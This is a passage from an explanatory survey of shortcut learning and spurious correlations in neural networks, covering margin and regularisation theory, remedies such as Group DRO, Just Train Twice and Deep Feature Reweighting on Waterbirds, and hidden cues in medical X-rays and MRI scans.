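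Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that this can favour a spurious feature over a perfect core feature. Each of their inputs contains 300 numbers. The core feature always equals the label. The spurious feature is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples. The rest are noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data with the spurious correlation reversed. It classified all the training examples correctly, but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

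The classifier relies on the spurious feature because that feature is large. A weight of 0.1 on it produces a margin of 1, while the core feature needs a weight of 1. Relying on the spurious feature gives the exceptions the wrong sign, but the classifier can use the noise inputs to correct them. Matching the noise weights to one exception raises that example's margin by an amount proportional to about 300 and shifts any other example's margin up or down by only about 17 on the same scale. Puli and colleagues prove that with few enough exceptions, enough noise inputs and a large enough spurious feature, the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature. Both features are equally simple in form here, so this mechanism differs from a preference for linear rules over XOR.

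Their remedy is to stop rewarding margins beyond a certain size, which also limits the classifier's confidence. One version adds a penalty on the square of the log-odds. In the linear task, if there are more examples than inputs, only a classifier that relies entirely on the core feature can have the same margin on every example. On CivilComments, the collection of online comments, four such losses raised worst-group accuracy from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, they raised it from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. The CelebA gain is less certain, because each method had only two runs and the results of ordinary training varied widely.

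Large margins probably don't fully explain the preference for shortcuts. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the preference persisted when they controlled the margin.

Training can also preserve a spurious feature that the max-margin classifier would ignore. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed a noiseless task with one core feature and one spurious feature, each a single number. The early steps increase the weight on the spurious feature, because every example still contributes equally to the update and most examples increase that weight. In later steps, the spurious feature's influence relative to the core feature falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million would only halve that influence.

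The researchers tested this with image networks by making ten copies of every majority image. The copies contained no new information, but the networks relied more on the spurious feature.

### Memorising the exceptions

A network with many more weights than training examples can fit every example, so it can use a spurious feature for most of them and memorise the exceptions. In 1,000 pictures from the camel example, the outline is misleading in about 100 and the ground in about 50. A network that relies on the outline has to memorise twice as many as one that relies on the ground. Memorising a picture requires extra weight on its accidental details, so the solution with the smallest weights uses the ground.

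Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this argument for linear classifiers in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They also trained networks of different sizes on CelebA, where blond men are rare, and gave each group equal total weight in the loss. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group. The largest networks made no errors on the training data but misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, even though their average error was lower.

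Equal weighting did not prevent this because, once a network can fit every example, the weights in the loss no longer affect which solution it approaches. Removing majority examples does affect the solution, because it reduces how many pictures a network would have to memorise if it relied on the core feature. A large network trained on only 3.4% of the CelebA training data, balanced across groups, had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

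Nagarajan and colleagues extend the argument to core features that predict the label perfectly. They found that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more images, possibly because a larger collection contains more difficult cases. A classifier that uses the core feature only for the minority therefore needs much smaller weights on it than one that uses it for every image, and it can classify the majority with a small weight on the spurious feature.

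A large network is neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem. Puli and colleagues' classifier had fewer weights than training examples, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's network was never trained on the same example twice. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups in an artificial dataset equal in size, larger models did better on the worst-performing group. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) reports that in a regression setting, adding parameters generally improved or stabilised performance on minority groups.

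### When more data removes a shortcut and when it adds one

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts:

total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label,

where N is the number of examples. A label costs −log₂ p bits if the rule gave it a probability of p. A rule that states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time pays 0.15 bits for each correct prediction and 3.32 for each error, or 0.47 on average.

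In an invented example, a classifier can tell camels from cows by three calibrated rules. The first uses the ground, is right 90% of the time, and takes 100 bits to describe. The second uses the animal's shape, is right 95% of the time, and takes 1,000 bits. The third combines the shape with small details that reveal which camera took the picture, since some cameras were used mostly to photograph camels. It is right 99% of the time and takes 5,000 bits.

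| Rule | Bits per label | Total for 1,000 pictures | Total for 10,000 | Total for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 0.47 | **569** | 4,790 | 47,000 |
| Shape | 0.29 | 1,286 | **3,864** | 29,640 |
| Shape and camera | 0.08 | 5,081 | 5,808 | **13,080** |

The ground gives the shortest description up to about 4,900 pictures, the shape from there to about 19,500, and the third rule beyond that. More data removes a simple shortcut if the core feature is more accurate, but still more data can add a complicated one. The third rule would fail with new cameras, so a developer who wants the classifier to work elsewhere could be better off with 10,000 pictures than with 100,000.

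Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on networks trained to decide whether a digit in a handwritten image was below or above five. The digit's colour was a simple spurious feature, and small watermarks, whose patterns differed between environments, were a complicated one. To find out which feature a network used, they shuffled each feature across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. As predicted, networks moved from colour to digit shape as the training set grew, and in another set-up from digit shape to watermarks. Adding more watermark patterns delayed the move to watermarks.

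The correlation between the predicted and observed sizes at which networks switched was 0.976. But the predictions used measurements of how quickly similar networks learned each feature when the others were uninformative. The result therefore shows that the speed at which networks learn each feature on its own predicts which one they will use when several are available. The networks also switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

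### Regularisation

Developers use regularisation, which discourages large weights, to prevent overfitting. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show that it can also increase reliance on a spurious feature. They studied linear regression with a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. In their setup, the label depends only on the core feature and noise. To measure spurious reliance, they replaced the core feature with an unrelated one, like swapping a boat for a truck but keeping the blue background, and checked whether the prediction still correlated with the original label.

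Two numbers are enough to see the effect. Suppose the outcome equals the core number, the spurious number has a correlation of 0.9 with it, both have a variance of 1, and there is unlimited data. The best weights are then:

| Strength of the penalty | Weight on the core number | Weight on the spurious number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

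The penalty on two moderate weights is lower than on one large weight, so the regression shifts some of the weight to the spurious number. A very strong penalty shrinks both weights, so the predictions become small and depend less on the spurious number, but that number's share of the total weight still rises, from 24% at a penalty of 0.1 to 47% at 10.

With limited and noisy data, some penalty usually improves predictions. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where increasing the penalty still increases reliance on the spurious feature. A developer who chooses the penalty by its test loss on data from the original source will therefore accept some of this reliance.

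They also measure how simple a feature is by how much of its variation lies along a few directions. A background whose pixels all change together is simple by this measure. When they made the backgrounds of boats and trucks less simple, the classifier relied on them less. They also showed that a large network with a fixed random first layer behaves like linear regression with an additional penalty, even when the developer sets none.

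Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger regularisation reduced worst-group error in large networks. They trained these networks as classifiers with equal weight for each group, so the two results are compatible, but neither gives a general rule for choosing the penalty.

### Changing the preference

The preference for simple features depends partly on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon, a newer training algorithm, on networks without ReLU or similar operations. Gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the others one after another, while the simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed. This removes one form of simplicity bias, but the paper also cites a suggestion that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features. *From the Loss Landscape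 to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that a method based on the strongest components of a network's training did get networks to use the photographs in Shah and colleagues' task.

The preference also depends on the activation function, the operation inside each neuron. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with a flexible curve and adjusted its shape automatically. Each training image joined a digit to a photograph, and both halves predicted which of ten classes the image belonged to. A ReLU network relied only on the digits, so its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the class. The researchers then learned one curve for each half, choosing the shape that gave the best accuracy on validation images where only that half predicted the class. New networks with these curves relied more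 on the chosen half, even though both halves still predicted the class in their training images.

This shows that a network trained with SGD need not rely on the simplest feature. But the researchers needed images in which the digit no longer predicted the class to find the right curve, and a developer who does not know the spurious feature has no such images. The networks also remained less accurate on the photographs than a network trained on images in which only the photograph was informative. With enough further training, they went back to relying mainly on the digits.

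## Waterbirds: reweighting rare examples and retraining the last layer

If a developer knows which feature is spurious, the most useful examples are those where that feature suggests the wrong label, because a classifier that relies on it gets them wrong. Researchers often compare ways of using such examples on the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (lakes and oceans) or land (forests). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, the same proportions as for sand and grass in the camel example.

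The test accuracies below are for ordinary training and come from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*.

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 97.3%, but this average weights each group by its share of the training data, so the two rare groups make up only 5% of it. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on the "wrong" background, and the classifier is right about 86% of the time.

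The network does learn to recognise the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A second network, trained without any images from the rare groups, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the ordinary test images and 94% on grey. The network's score for each class is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as the two cues add up in the camel example. The background therefore outweighs what the network has learned about the bird without replacing it.

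### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

minimise over the network's weights: max over groups g of L_g,

where L_g is the average loss in group g. The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, with all four weights equal at first, and repeats two steps:

1. Raise the weights of groups with a high loss: q_g ← q_g e^(ηL_g) / Σ_h q_h e^(ηL_h), where the sum runs over all groups h.
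2. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted loss Σ_g q_g L_g.

The usual step size η is 0.01, so the weights change gradually. If one group's loss stays at 1.5 and the other three groups' losses stay at 0.1, the first group's weight rises from 25% to 57% over a hundred steps.

Like equal group weights, Group DRO does little once a network can fit every training image. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to that point, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. On the celebrity portraits in CelebA, both methods reached 41.1%.

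The researchers therefore added a much stronger penalty on large weights, which kept the networks from fitting all the training data. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds then fell to 21.3%, while with Group DRO it rose to 84.6%. But the smallest group was still 15.4 percentage points less accurate in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. To correct this, they added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%.

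After a wider search for good settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group and 93.5% on average, compared with 63.7% and 97.0% for ordinary training. A simpler method, which draws images from each group equally often, reached 88.0% and 95.1%. Most of the worst-group improvement on Waterbirds therefore came from balancing the groups, and adjusting the weights during training added only 3.4 points. The adjustment mattered more on MultiNLI, where Group DRO reached 77.7% in the worst group and equal sampling only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training.

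### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) uses the mistakes of a first model instead:

1. Train a network for a limited time and collect the set E of training images that it misclassifies.
2. Train a new network that counts each image in E λ times: loss = λ × (sum of losses in E) + (sum of losses outside E).

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues trained the first network for 60 passes through the data and set λ to 100. The second network reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group and 93.3% on average.

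The method relies on the first model's errors coming largely from the rare groups. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how large that share should be. Suppose the background matches the label in a share ρ of the images, and the first model's answer matches the background in all but a share ε of each group. The rare groups' share of the errors is then

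(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%.

The share in Liu and colleagues' experiment was lower. Based on their figures, E contained about 257 images, of which only about 46% came from the rare groups (49 waterbirds on land and 69 landbirds on water). More than half (136) were waterbirds on water, their usual background, and hardly any were landbirds on land.

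The group sizes suggest why. Only 56 of the 3,554 training images with a land background show a waterbird, so the background alone gives log-odds of −4.1 for "waterbird". A water background gives only +1.7, because waterbirds are scarce overall. A model that starts from these values will misclassify most waterbirds on land, many landbirds on water and some waterbirds on water, but almost no landbirds on land. JTT therefore corrects for the scarcity of waterbirds as well as for the background, and both corrections matter. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from E, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. When they replaced each image in E with a random one from the same group, it stayed at 86.0%, so the mix of groups matters more than the particular images.

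JTT still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first training run and the value of λ by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, ten points lower than with ordinary training. Choosing by worst-group accuracy on only a tenth of the validation set, 119 images, gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, but using a twentieth gave only 76.0%.

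### Deep Feature Reweighting

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) builds on the finding that the network already recognises the birds. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of features z(x) that the earlier layers have extracted from the image x. DFR changes only this layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, then freeze every layer except the last.
2. Collect a separate set of images with equal numbers from each group.
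3. Fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression: log-odds for "waterbird" = w · z(x) + b.

In the original training data, a water background is 19 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds, so seeing one raises the log-odds of a waterbird by ln 19 = 2.94. In the balanced set, it is equally common among both and doesn't change the log-odds, so giving weight to the background doesn't help the new layer classify the birds. Garg and colleagues list DFR's accuracy as 92.1% in the worst group and 96.7% on average.

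Kirichenko and colleagues found that fitting the new layer to images the network had not been trained on worked significantly better than reusing its training images. This is probably because the network has already fitted the training images, so they provide less information about which features work on new images.

DFR can only reweight features that the network has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images like those of Shah and colleagues, which join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a harder cue. When the 0 or 1 always matched the label in training, the networks again relied on it alone. Logistic regression on the networks' internal features could still recover the harder cue when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but did less well when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the 0 or 1 matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the regression recovered all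 three kinds of harder cue almost completely.

### What each method has to know about the groups

| Method | Group labels for training images | Group labels for other images | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | to choose settings | 72.6% | 97.3% |
| Group DRO | all | to choose settings | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Just Train Twice | none | to choose settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
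| Deep Feature Reweighting | none | to fit the last layer and choose settings | 92.1% | 96.7% |

All three remedies require someone to identify the background as the problem and label at least some images by background. The labelled images in Waterbirds are also unusually helpful, because half the waterbirds in the validation set are on land. There are roughly 130 of these images, more than twice as many as in the training set. DFR can train on them, while Group DRO uses them only to choose settings, so the comparison favours DFR. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a developer who set aside a random part of the training data would have far fewer rare examples, which would make it harder to choose settings.

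Methods that emphasise high-loss images will also emphasise mislabelled ones, because an image with the wrong label has a high loss even if the classifier recognises the bird. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that flipping 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds reduced Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 52.2%. The paper's method gives more weight to training images that resemble correctly labelled validation images from the rare groups, and its worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 85.3%.

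### When the rare groups are missing

Sometimes a developer has no examples that contradict the spurious feature. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removed the 240 rare images from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% for ordinary training, from 82.2% to 27.6% for Group DRO and from 90.7% to 15.1% for DFR. Without the rare images the background identifies the label perfectly, so no reweighting can make the bird the better predictor. (Group DRO started lower here than in Sagawa and colleagues' study, probably because Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training by average accuracy.)

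They created the missing combinations of bird and background. They divided 287 images into a grid of patches, labelled each patch as bird or background, and trained a small network to do the same for the remaining images. A second network filled the hole that each bird left in its background. They then pasted the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds and trained the classifier on the results. The classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% without training on any original images from the rare groups. The filling did not have to be realistic, since using the average colour of the picture lowered accuracy by only about two points. Labels that missed the edges of the birds lowered it much more, presumably because parts of the birds stayed in the backgrounds.

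Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, remove the background's influence before the classifier sees the task. They use CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models that turn an image into a vector, or list of numbers. In these models, the vector for an object in a scene is close to the sum of the vectors for the object and the scene. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction, averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2. The method has two phases:

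1. Paste an object onto K random backgrounds and average the resulting vectors. The object's part is the same in all of them, while the variation due to the backgrounds shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The average, scaled to length 1, is the object's "anchor" a.
2. Retrain the model so that its vector v for the object on any background points towards the anchor, by minimising 1 − cos(v, a).

The researchers then froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its vectors. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90%, although neither the training nor the validation data contained any rare combinations. Both phases were necessary. When the researchers used two arbitrary vectors as anchors, one for each class, the model still scored 90.2% on artificial images like those it was trained on, but its worst-group accuracy on real photographs could be as low as 11.7%.

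Waterbirds is a favourable test for both methods, because its creators also made the test images by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas used the same collections of birds and scenes, although they report that their method also works on real photographs. Both methods require the developer to know that the background is irrelevant and to separate it from the object, so neither would help with a cue such as the wording of a sentence.

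Adding new backgrounds can also help when rare examples are available. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, used an image generator to make four versions of each training picture with different surroundings. They trained a network to give versions of the same bird similar internal representations, then applied Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% when they applied Group DRO to the generated pictures without this training.

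### Choosing which images to keep

Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, ask whether a better choice of existing images can reduce reliance on the background without group labels. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an image by a small number of recurring visual patterns, or "concepts", such as a branch or a feather texture. For a selection S of images, they compute

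F(S) = Σ_c ln(1 + total strength of concept c in S)

and repeatedly add the image that increases F the most. The logarithm favours concepts that are still scarce. The first image with a concept at strength 1 adds 0.69, while the hundred-and-first adds only 0.01. An image also gets credit for concepts in similar images, so that the method doesn't fill the selection with isolated oddities.

| Share of Waterbirds images kept | Worst-group accuracy, random choice | Worst-group accuracy, choice by concepts |
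|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.3% | 68.6% |
| 30% | 67.5% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| 100% | 80.1% | 80.1% |

Selecting training images by concept preserves most of the worst-group accuracy with far fewer images, but never exceeds the accuracy reached with the full dataset. It therefore reduces training compute without solving the background problem. This makes sense because the formula favors rare concepts, while a waterbird on land is a rare combination of common ones.

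### Whether benchmarks agree

Results on Waterbirds may not carry over to other problems. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They set out three conditions for a meaningful benchmark and concluded that some existing benchmarks do not measure how well methods work. They also judged several methods too unreliable for general use.

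Roder and Schweighofer's results show the same kind of disagreement. Besides Waterbirds, they used Spawrious, a collection of generated images of four dog breeds in six settings. In one version, each breed usually appears in its own setting during training and in another breed's setting during testing, but a tenth of the training images have a common setting. In the other version, which has no common setting, pairs of breeds share two settings during training, and the pairs swap settings for the test.

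| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 82.2% | 90.7% |
| Spawrious, with a common setting (medium difficulty) | 34.5% | 54.9% | 45.2% |
| Spawrious, with swapped settings (hard) | 51.3% | 47.1% | 39.1% |

DFR is the best of the three on Waterbirds and the worst in the last row, where both remedies score lower than ordinary training.

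Even on a single benchmark, scores depend heavily on training details. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 63.7% under different settings, while Zhang and colleagues report 80.1%. This range is wider than the gaps between most remedies, so a difference of one or two points between methods from separate studies is weak evidence that one is better.

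Bell and colleagues advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. To do this, developers have to know something about the spurious feature and whether the data contain exceptions to the correlation.

### Why abstaining can widen the gap

A developer may let a classifier abstain when it has low confidence and pass those cases to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets with classifiers trained in the ordinary way. As the classifiers abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst group often did not benefit. Its accuracy fell on CelebA, and on Waterbirds it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, it rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only half the sentence pairs, but accuracy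 in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

The explanation lies in the distribution of the margin, the log-odds of the correct label. (Jones and colleagues use half this value, which does not affect the argument.) A large positive margin is a confident correct answer, and a large negative margin is a confident mistake. If the classifier abstains whenever the margin m lies between −τ and τ, its accuracy on the remaining cases is

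P(m ≥ τ) / [P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ)].

Abstaining helps if most mistakes have margins near zero. In the rare groups, however, the background pushes the margin down, so the classifier makes many mistakes with high confidence.

In an invented example, the bird's contribution to the margin is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The background adds 2.94 in the common groups and subtracts 2.94 in the rare ones. The average margin is then 4.94 in the common groups and −0.94 in the rare groups. The classifier answers only when its confidence is at least 95%, which corresponds to τ = 2.94.

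| | Common groups | Rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstaining | 98% | 35% |
| Share of images answered | 79% | 27% |
| Accuracy on those images | 99.9% | 22% |

The classifier abstains more often in the rare groups, but it drops correct answers there faster than mistakes. If the margin has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the odds that an answer with margin t or −t is correct are e^(2μt/σ²). Greater confidence therefore makes an answer more likely to be correct when μ is positive and less likely when μ is negative. If the bird added 4 on average instead of 2, μ would be 1.06 in the rare groups, and abstaining would raise their accuracy from 66% to 80%.

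Jones and colleagues prove more generally that, for symmetric margin distributions that meet a condition on their shape, the accuracy without abstaining determines whether abstaining helps or hurts. Real margin distributions need not be symmetric, and the researchers found disproportionately many confident mistakes in the worst groups. This may be why the results on Waterbirds were mixed even though the classifier gets most of its worst group right.

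They also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers but spreads its abstentions evenly across the groups. The real classifiers did substantially worse in the worst group. Estimating confidence with dropout instead gave similar results. Reducing the gap before allowing the classifier to abstain did help. With networks trained by Group DRO, abstaining improved accuracy in every group, but Group DRO again requires group labels for the training images.

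He, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations*, instead use the network's confidence to look for spurious features. For each feature in the last layer, they multiply its value by its weight for a class and by the probability that the network gives to that class. The average over the class's training images estimates how much the feature adds to the network's confidence. They zero the weights of the features that add most, then refit the other weights on the original training data. They reason that spurious features are often less noisy than core features, so a network trained on biased data gains more confidence from them. The method could also erase a core feature if it is the clearest cue. They report that this version achieved a relative improvement of 4% to 5% over earlier methods on Waterbirds. It needs no group labels for the training images, but they chose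 how many features to erase by accuracy on unbiased images, so they still needed some examples in which the background did not predict the bird.

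## Medical scans: finding cues that nobody has labelled

The remedies for Waterbirds work because someone has identified the background as the problem. With medical images, developers often don't know which feature is spurious, and people can't see some of these features.

### Cues in X-rays and MRI scans

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospitals, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on patients from a third hospital network, in Indiana.

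Even at the training hospitals, the network was less useful than one would expect from its combined AUC of 0.931. Its AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. The combined figure is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. The log-odds of pneumonia are 3.8 higher for an X-ray from Mount Sinai than for one from NIH.

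A separate network identified which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from, and was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But it could still have identified the hospital without the tokens. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and in NIH images an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

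These results show that a network can recognise the hospital, but they do not show that the pneumonia classifier did so. The researchers therefore built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
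| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gap in the last row is too large to be due to chance.

Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers later found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one department's images had inverted colours.

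Some cues hold at every hospital but are medically useless. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists chest drains as a documented example. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier can detect the drain instead of the collapse. Zech and colleagues point out that it may then miss patients in the emergency department who have not yet been treated.

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling described networks they had trained to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). The networks were surprisingly accurate, although *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the accuracy for beans only moderate. They used differences between X-ray machines and clinical sites, which presumably correlate with diet because the sites serve different populations. Removing such cues had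 little effect, because the networks used others instead.

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) built spurious correlations into training sets of real MRI scans from breast cancer patients. In one set, every image with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every image without one from a 3-tesla scanner. People cannot tell by eye which magnetic field strength produced an image. A network trained on this set reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same correlation, but 52% on test images without it. The results were almost identical when the images differed in orientation instead, with the tumour images one way up and the others upside down.

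Other cues did much less damage. When all the tumour images came from white patients and all the others from Asian patients, test accuracy was 72%, close to the 77% the same network reached when trained on a small dataset with no built-in cue. Ethnicity and field strength were each perfectly correlated with the label, but ethnicity is presumably much harder to detect from a breast scan. The harm a cue does therefore depends on how easily the network can detect it, as expected from research on simplicity bias.

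### Heatmaps of influential pixels

To find such cues, developers can examine what influenced a classifier's answers. A heatmap colours each pixel of an image by its contribution to the classifier's score. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a common method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the score and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the pixels:

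R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Here R_j is the share assigned to neuron j in one layer, z_ij is the contribution of neuron i in the previous layer to the input of neuron j, and the sum over k covers all the neurons that feed into j.

Suppose a pneumonia score of 4 comes from two neurons, which contribute 3 and 1. The first neuron gets two thirds of its input from a metal token and one third from the lungs, while the second gets all its input from the lungs. LRP then assigns 2 points to the token and 1 + 1 = 2 to the lungs. The shares always add up to the original score, so the heatmap shows that half the score came from the token.

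A heatmap covers only one image, so it cannot reveal a cue that is absent from that image. It also shows which region the network used, but not which feature within it. *Mask of Truth* found that in photographs of the retina, a network can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature. Field strength is even harder to identify from a heatmap, because it affects every pixel.

### SpRAy: sorting thousands of heatmaps

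Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for patterns across many heatmaps. Delzer and Bender describe these steps:

1. Compute a heatmap h_i for every image. The heatmap can also show the contributions of neurons in a deeper layer instead of pixels, which helps with cues that overlap in the image.
2. Compute the similarity of each pair, for example s_ij = e^(−‖h_i − h_j‖²/2σ²), and set it to zero unless one heatmap is among the other's nearest neighbours. This creates a network of links between similar heatmaps.
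3. Use the links to give each image a short list of coordinates, so that strongly linked images end up close together. (The coordinates come from the first few eigenvectors of the matrix I − D⁻¹S, where S contains the similarities and D the total similarity of each image.)
4. Find clusters of images in these coordinates and have a person work out what the images in each cluster have in common.

In one test, half of the handwritten zeros in a training set were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clusters, one that the classifier recognised by colour and one that it recognised by shape. A developer can use these clusters as group labels for methods such as Group DRO.

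SpRAy depends on the spurious feature producing similar heatmaps in many images. If only a few images show a pattern, they may not form a cluster, and the clusters that do appear may reflect something else. Recognising that a cluster reflects a spurious feature also takes some knowledge of the subject.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows the smallest realistic edit that changes the classifier's prediction. A program produces one by repeatedly adjusting the original image to raise the other class's score until the prediction flips. Changing pixels freely usually produces imperceptible noise that fools the classifier but doesn't explain its prediction, so the program makes its changes through an image generator trained on similar images.

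Delzer and Bender give the example of a classifier trained to recognise smiles. In its training data, smiling people usually had a bolder watermark in the corner of the picture. Some counterfactuals turned up the corners of the mouth. These are "true" counterfactuals, because the person is now smiling. Others only made the watermark bolder. These are "false" counterfactuals, because the classifier's answer changed while the correct answer did not.

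Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) prevents later counterfactuals for an image from repeating the changes in earlier ones, so a series can reveal several cues. Unlike a heatmap, a counterfactual shows which property matters as well as where it is. But it can only show changes that the generator can draw, and someone has to judge whether the correct answer has changed, which is easy for smiles but hard for tissue samples. *RoentMod* uses edited chest X-rays in a similar way to find and correct shortcuts.

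### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected cue

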